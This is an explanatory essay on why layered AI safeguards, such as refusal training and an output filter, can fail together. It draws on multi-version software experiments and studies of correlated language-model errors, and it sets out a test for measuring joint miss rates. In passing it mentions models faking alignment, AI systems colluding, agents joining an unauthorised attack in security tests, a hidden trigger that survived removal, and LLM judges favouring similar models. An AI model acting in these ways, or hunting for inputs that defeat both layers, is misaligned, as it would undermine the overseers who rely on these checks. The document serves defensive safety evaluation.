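For example, suppose half of all harmful requests pose as fiction and the other half are in an obscure language. The refusal training misses 1.5 per cent of the fiction requests and 0.5 per cent of the obscure-language ones, an average of 1 per cent. If the filter has the same two miss rates, 1 request in 8,000 gets past both safeguards. If the filter's rates are swapped, its average is still 1 per cent, but only about 1 request in 13,300 gets past both.

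A filter that misses more harmful answers on average can therefore be the better choice. If a filter misses 5 per cent of all harmful answers, including 5 per cent of those that got past the refusal training, both safeguards fail together at a rate of 1 in 2,000. With the filter that misses 1 per cent on average but 10.9 per cent of those that got past the refusal training, the rate is 1 in 900.

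Littlewood and Miller showed that, in theory, differently designed versions of a program can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that aircraft makers have disagreed about whether deliberately designing software differently is worthwhile. Airbus put differently designed software in the flight controls of several airliners. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers. Those conversations help to catch errors in the requirements, which matters because two teams that faithfully follow the same wrong requirement will produce the same fault.

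Testing can also make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may reduce the differences between programs. The same could happen if AI developers train a model and its filter on the same list of known jailbreaks. Both layers would get better at stopping the listed attacks, and the attacks that still worked might be the ones neither layer had seen.

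### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

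Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 input in 100. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such inputs, given their individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The tenfold excess is an average over pairs that behaved very differently, as a few of them show.

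| Programs | Failures of each in a million tests | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 0.1 | 71 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Program 20 failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs overall, but it failed on every input that program 8 failed on, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Programs 6 and 22 failed close to independently, although program 22 was the least reliable program. Nobody could have identified the good pairs from the individual failure rates, so a developer needs to measure the conditional miss rate for the two layers it uses.

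About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but unreliable when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 37 times and another 231 times, and the second failed whenever the first did. Knight and Leveson had carefully checked the specification and did not blame it for the shared faults, which arose because programmers working separately had misunderstood the same things.

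The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. Advocates of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. For AI safeguards, the experiment is good evidence that using separate teams does not guarantee independent failures. It cannot provide a value of β for a model and a filter, because these learn from data and face users who choose their inputs deliberately.

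According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with producing many versions of a program from the same specification. If a single model writes all the versions, its misunderstandings could appear in all of them. Using several models would help only if they misunderstand different things.

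### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

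The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a conditional miss rate, meaning how often one model errs when the other does. A filter that can only pass or block an answer has just one way to miss a harmful one, so for two such filters the figure would always be 100 per cent.

Whether two models give the same wrong answer matters when one marks the other's work by comparing it with its own answer, because the marker accepts a wrong answer only if it gives the same one. Suppose the marker is wrong on half of the questions that the other model gets wrong. If their answers match 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the marker accepts 30 per cent of the other model's wrong answers. If they matched only by chance, one time in three, it would accept about 17 per cent. Kim and colleagues found that models used in this way overrated models less accurate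 than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Buying the two models from different companies only partly solves the problem. In the larger set, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models agreed more often even after allowing for both factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Using these two as separate checks would have given a developer little more protection than using one.

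The study also simulates a system with many layers, in which 20 employers each pick a language model at random to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview from any employer. In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were unsuitable, so not all of the agreement is error, but the result shows that multiplying the layers' separate failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they all fail together when they judge the same cases.

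*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to β. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Zero means the two rates are equal, and one means the models always agree.

For two safeguards that each either stop or miss a harmful case, the measure (κ) converts directly into a conditional miss rate. Let m be the miss rate of each layer and w the share of cases that both miss. The layers give the same result in a share 1 − 2m + 2w of cases, compared with 1 − 2m + 2m² if they are independent. Dividing the excess agreement by the largest possible excess gives

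κ = (w − m²) / (m − m²),

and rearranging gives a conditional miss rate of

w/m = m + κ(1 − m).

With m = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, this is 0.109, the same as in the opening example. For layers like these, κ and β are the same quantity.

Goel and colleagues' published values cannot be used directly in this formula because they come from multiple-choice exams, not attempts to get harmful answers. The trend is still worrying because the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more. The researchers found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group from different developers.

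If the same holds for safeguards, better models could improve each layer without much improving the pair. If each layer's miss rate halved from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent but β rose from 10 to 21 per cent, about 1 request in 900 would still get through both layers.

In a separate test, nine models judged answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. A large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues note that this correlation does not establish a cause. But a filter built from a language model also judges model outputs, so it is safest to assume that it will be lenient towards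 a model like itself.

Copies of one model are the extreme case, because copying a program copies its design faults. In security tests during 2026, many agents running on one developer's models joined the same unauthorised attack, so counting each agent as an independent check on the others would have been a mistake. Safeguards at different laboratories can also fail together. If several laboratories hire the same contractor to set up their tests, one configuration mistake could weaken the tests at all of them.

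A second copy can still help if it receives a different input. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered inputs that had made a program fail, then ran the program again. The chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. Running a filter again on a paraphrase of the answer might therefore catch many of its misses or almost none, and the only way to find out is to test it on real misses.

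### Training methods with common weaknesses

The evidence so far concerns finished programs and models. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask whether different techniques for making a model safe would fail under the same conditions. They calculate that ten independent techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 1 time in 10, and nine of the techniques would add no protection.

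They compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers refuse to accept the cost or the loss of performance
- AI capabilities grow very fast or in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general
- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
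- a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations

The most common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. A variant uses feedback from another AI model instead. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The overlaps below count the conditions that make both techniques in a pair fail.

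| Pair of techniques | Shared weaknesses, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Human feedback and AI feedback | 5 |
| Human feedback and debate | 4 |
| Human feedback and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |
| Human feedback and Scientist AI | 0, with one unclear |

The techniques that developers can most easily afford share the most weaknesses, because they all adjust a model in similar ways after its main training. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering. These two techniques share only one weakness, dangerous behaviour in new situations, which affects every listed technique except Scientist AI.

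These counts show where joint failures might occur, not how often they do. Dung and Mai based their analysis, which they call exploratory, on published research and ran no experiments. The table gives equal weight to a shared weakness that arises every day and one that almost never arises, although the rare one matters less. Some entries are also debatable. For iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for AI systems to solve, the text raises deception and collusion as possible problems, but the table marks it as free of both.

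The analysis also leaves out filters, monitoring and other safeguards around a finished model, so it offers little evidence on how well refusal training and a filter would work together. It is relevant, though, to any plan to count several training methods as separate layers. Dung and Mai cite one experiment in which three standard methods together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Goel and colleagues mention a case in which researchers found that "unlearning", a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, worked much like refusal training, although its inventors had proposed it as an additional safeguard.

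### A test of the two layers together

None of these studies gives a conditional miss rate for a particular assistant, but its developer can measure one.

1. Fix the versions of the model and the filter, and write down what counts as a harmful answer.
2. Send the model a large number of varied harmful requests that neither layer saw in training.
3. Collect the harmful answers that the model gives.
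4. Run the filter on all of these answers and count how many it passes.

As in a test of a single layer, if the filter catches all of about 300 harmful answers, testers can put its conditional miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At a true miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. If the model wrongly answers 1 harmful request in 100, testers must send about 30,000 harmful requests to get 300 harmful answers.

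| Conditional miss rate to rule out | Harmful answers needed, with none passed | Harmful requests needed | Combined rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The last column assumes that the model's own miss rate is exactly 1 in 100. Greater confidence needs more cases. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure for 95 per cent confidence, and about 4,600 for 99 per cent. This approach is infeasible for the failure rates that aviation requires. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at such rates, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently.

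A developer can discover a serious problem without using all 30,000 requests. If β is 10 per cent, the filter will probably pass about three of the first 30 harmful answers. If it passes 30 out of 300, the estimate of β is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 14 per cent.

Better refusal training increases the number of requests the test needs. If the model answered only 1 harmful request in 1,000, the developer would need 300,000 requests to collect the same 300 answers. Regulators had a similar problem with engines, because shutdowns became so rare that they provided little evidence about shared causes.

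The 300 answers must also be independent. Suppose they come from 30 jailbreaks, each in ten slightly different wordings, and the filter always treats the ten wordings alike. The developer then has only 30 independent cases, and a perfect score rules out only failure rates above 10 per cent.

People should decide which answers are harmful. If a language model does the grading and misses the same harmful answers as the filter, it will mark the joint failures as harmless, and the developer will count none. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experimenters for a similar mistake, assuming that an output was correct whenever two programs agreed on it. Human grading is practical here because the model refuses almost all of the 30,000 requests, which leaves only a few hundred answers to read.

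### When the result no longer applies

The test bounds the average rate at which both layers fail on requests like those it contains, and users can raise that rate by looking for weak points. Suppose 1 harmful request in 100,000 takes a form that defeats both layers every time. A test with 30,000 requests has a 74 per cent chance of containing no such requests, and even if it contained one, the overall rate would still look low. A user who discovers that form and publishes it can make it common within days, and the bound would then no longer apply to the requests the safeguards receive, even though the safeguards had not changed.

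Littlewood and colleagues point out that a program's measured reliability in one environment cannot be used to predict its reliability in another. They were writing about systems such as the protection software of a nuclear reactor, which, like AI safeguards, faces rare and difficult inputs. AI safeguards may also face an adversary that studies them and produces the inputs most likely to defeat them.

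The bound also stops applying when either layer changes. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the tests run since then, because a bad fix can do unlimited damage. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer makes daily updates, so under this rule it would have to send another 30,000 requests and read another few hundred answers every day.

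A developer who finds a joint failure needs to test more harmful answers to support the 1 per cent bound. If the filter stays as it is, one joint failure raises the total needed from about 300 to 473. If the developer retrains the filter on the answer it missed, the count restarts from zero with new requests, because the filter has now seen the old ones.

Updating the model can raise the filter's conditional miss rate from 1 per cent to 10 per cent even if the filter is unchanged. The new model will refuse some requests that the old one answered and answer some that the old one refused, so the filter will receive a different set of harmful answers.
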